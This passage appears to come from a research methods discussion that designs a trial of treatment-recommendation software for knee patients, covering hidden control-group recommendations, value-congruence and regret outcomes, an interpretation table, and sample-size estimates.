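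Researchers can measure how much a recommendation influences uptake if they also store a hidden recommendation for each patient in the control group. The Taiwanese trial of screening advice did not do this. Suppose the software recommends surgery for 200 patients in each group. If 140 choose surgery after seeing the recommendation, and 110 choose it without seeing it, the recommendation raised uptake by 15 percentage points among the patients who saw it. Researchers would do the same calculation for patients advised to exercise.

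To find out whether that influence was good, researchers would compare how many patients in each group chose the option that fitted the values they had reported earlier. This would be circular if the software had used all of the same answers to make its recommendation. Patients should therefore report their values in two ways, for instance by rating a list of goals and by choosing between short descriptions of life after each treatment. The software would receive only the ratings, and researchers would judge the fit using the choices between the descriptions.

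Regret would be a secondary outcome. Researchers would report it for each group as a whole, then separately for patients whose knees had improved and those whose knees had not. The separate results are useful for choosing between explanations, but they need careful interpretation because the recommendation may change who has surgery and therefore whose knees improve.

| Pattern in the recommendation group | Likeliest explanation |
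|---|---|
| Less conflict and regret, but no gain in knowledge or congruence | Reassurance |
| More congruent choices, with similar regret | Better decisions that the regret score missed |
| More patients choose what the software recommends, without more congruence | Steering |
| Less regret only among patients with poor results | Less self-blame |
| Less regret overall, but not among patients with equally good knees | Better treatment results |

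More than one of these could happen at once. A recommendation might help some patients choose well and comfort others without improving their choices, which is another reason to report the outcomes separately.

The main outcome would be whether patients made an informed choice that matched their values. Suppose 44% did so with information alone, which is about the share with good decision quality in the Danish trial. The researchers would then need roughly 390 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 54%, compared with about 1,000 to detect a 2-point difference in regret.

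Researchers would have to keep the same version of the software throughout, or record every change, and ask both groups about their use of other chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice, and the same record would be useful here. If the software detects a reason why an operation would be dangerous for a patient in the control group, her surgeon has to be told, even though the recommendations are otherwise hidden.
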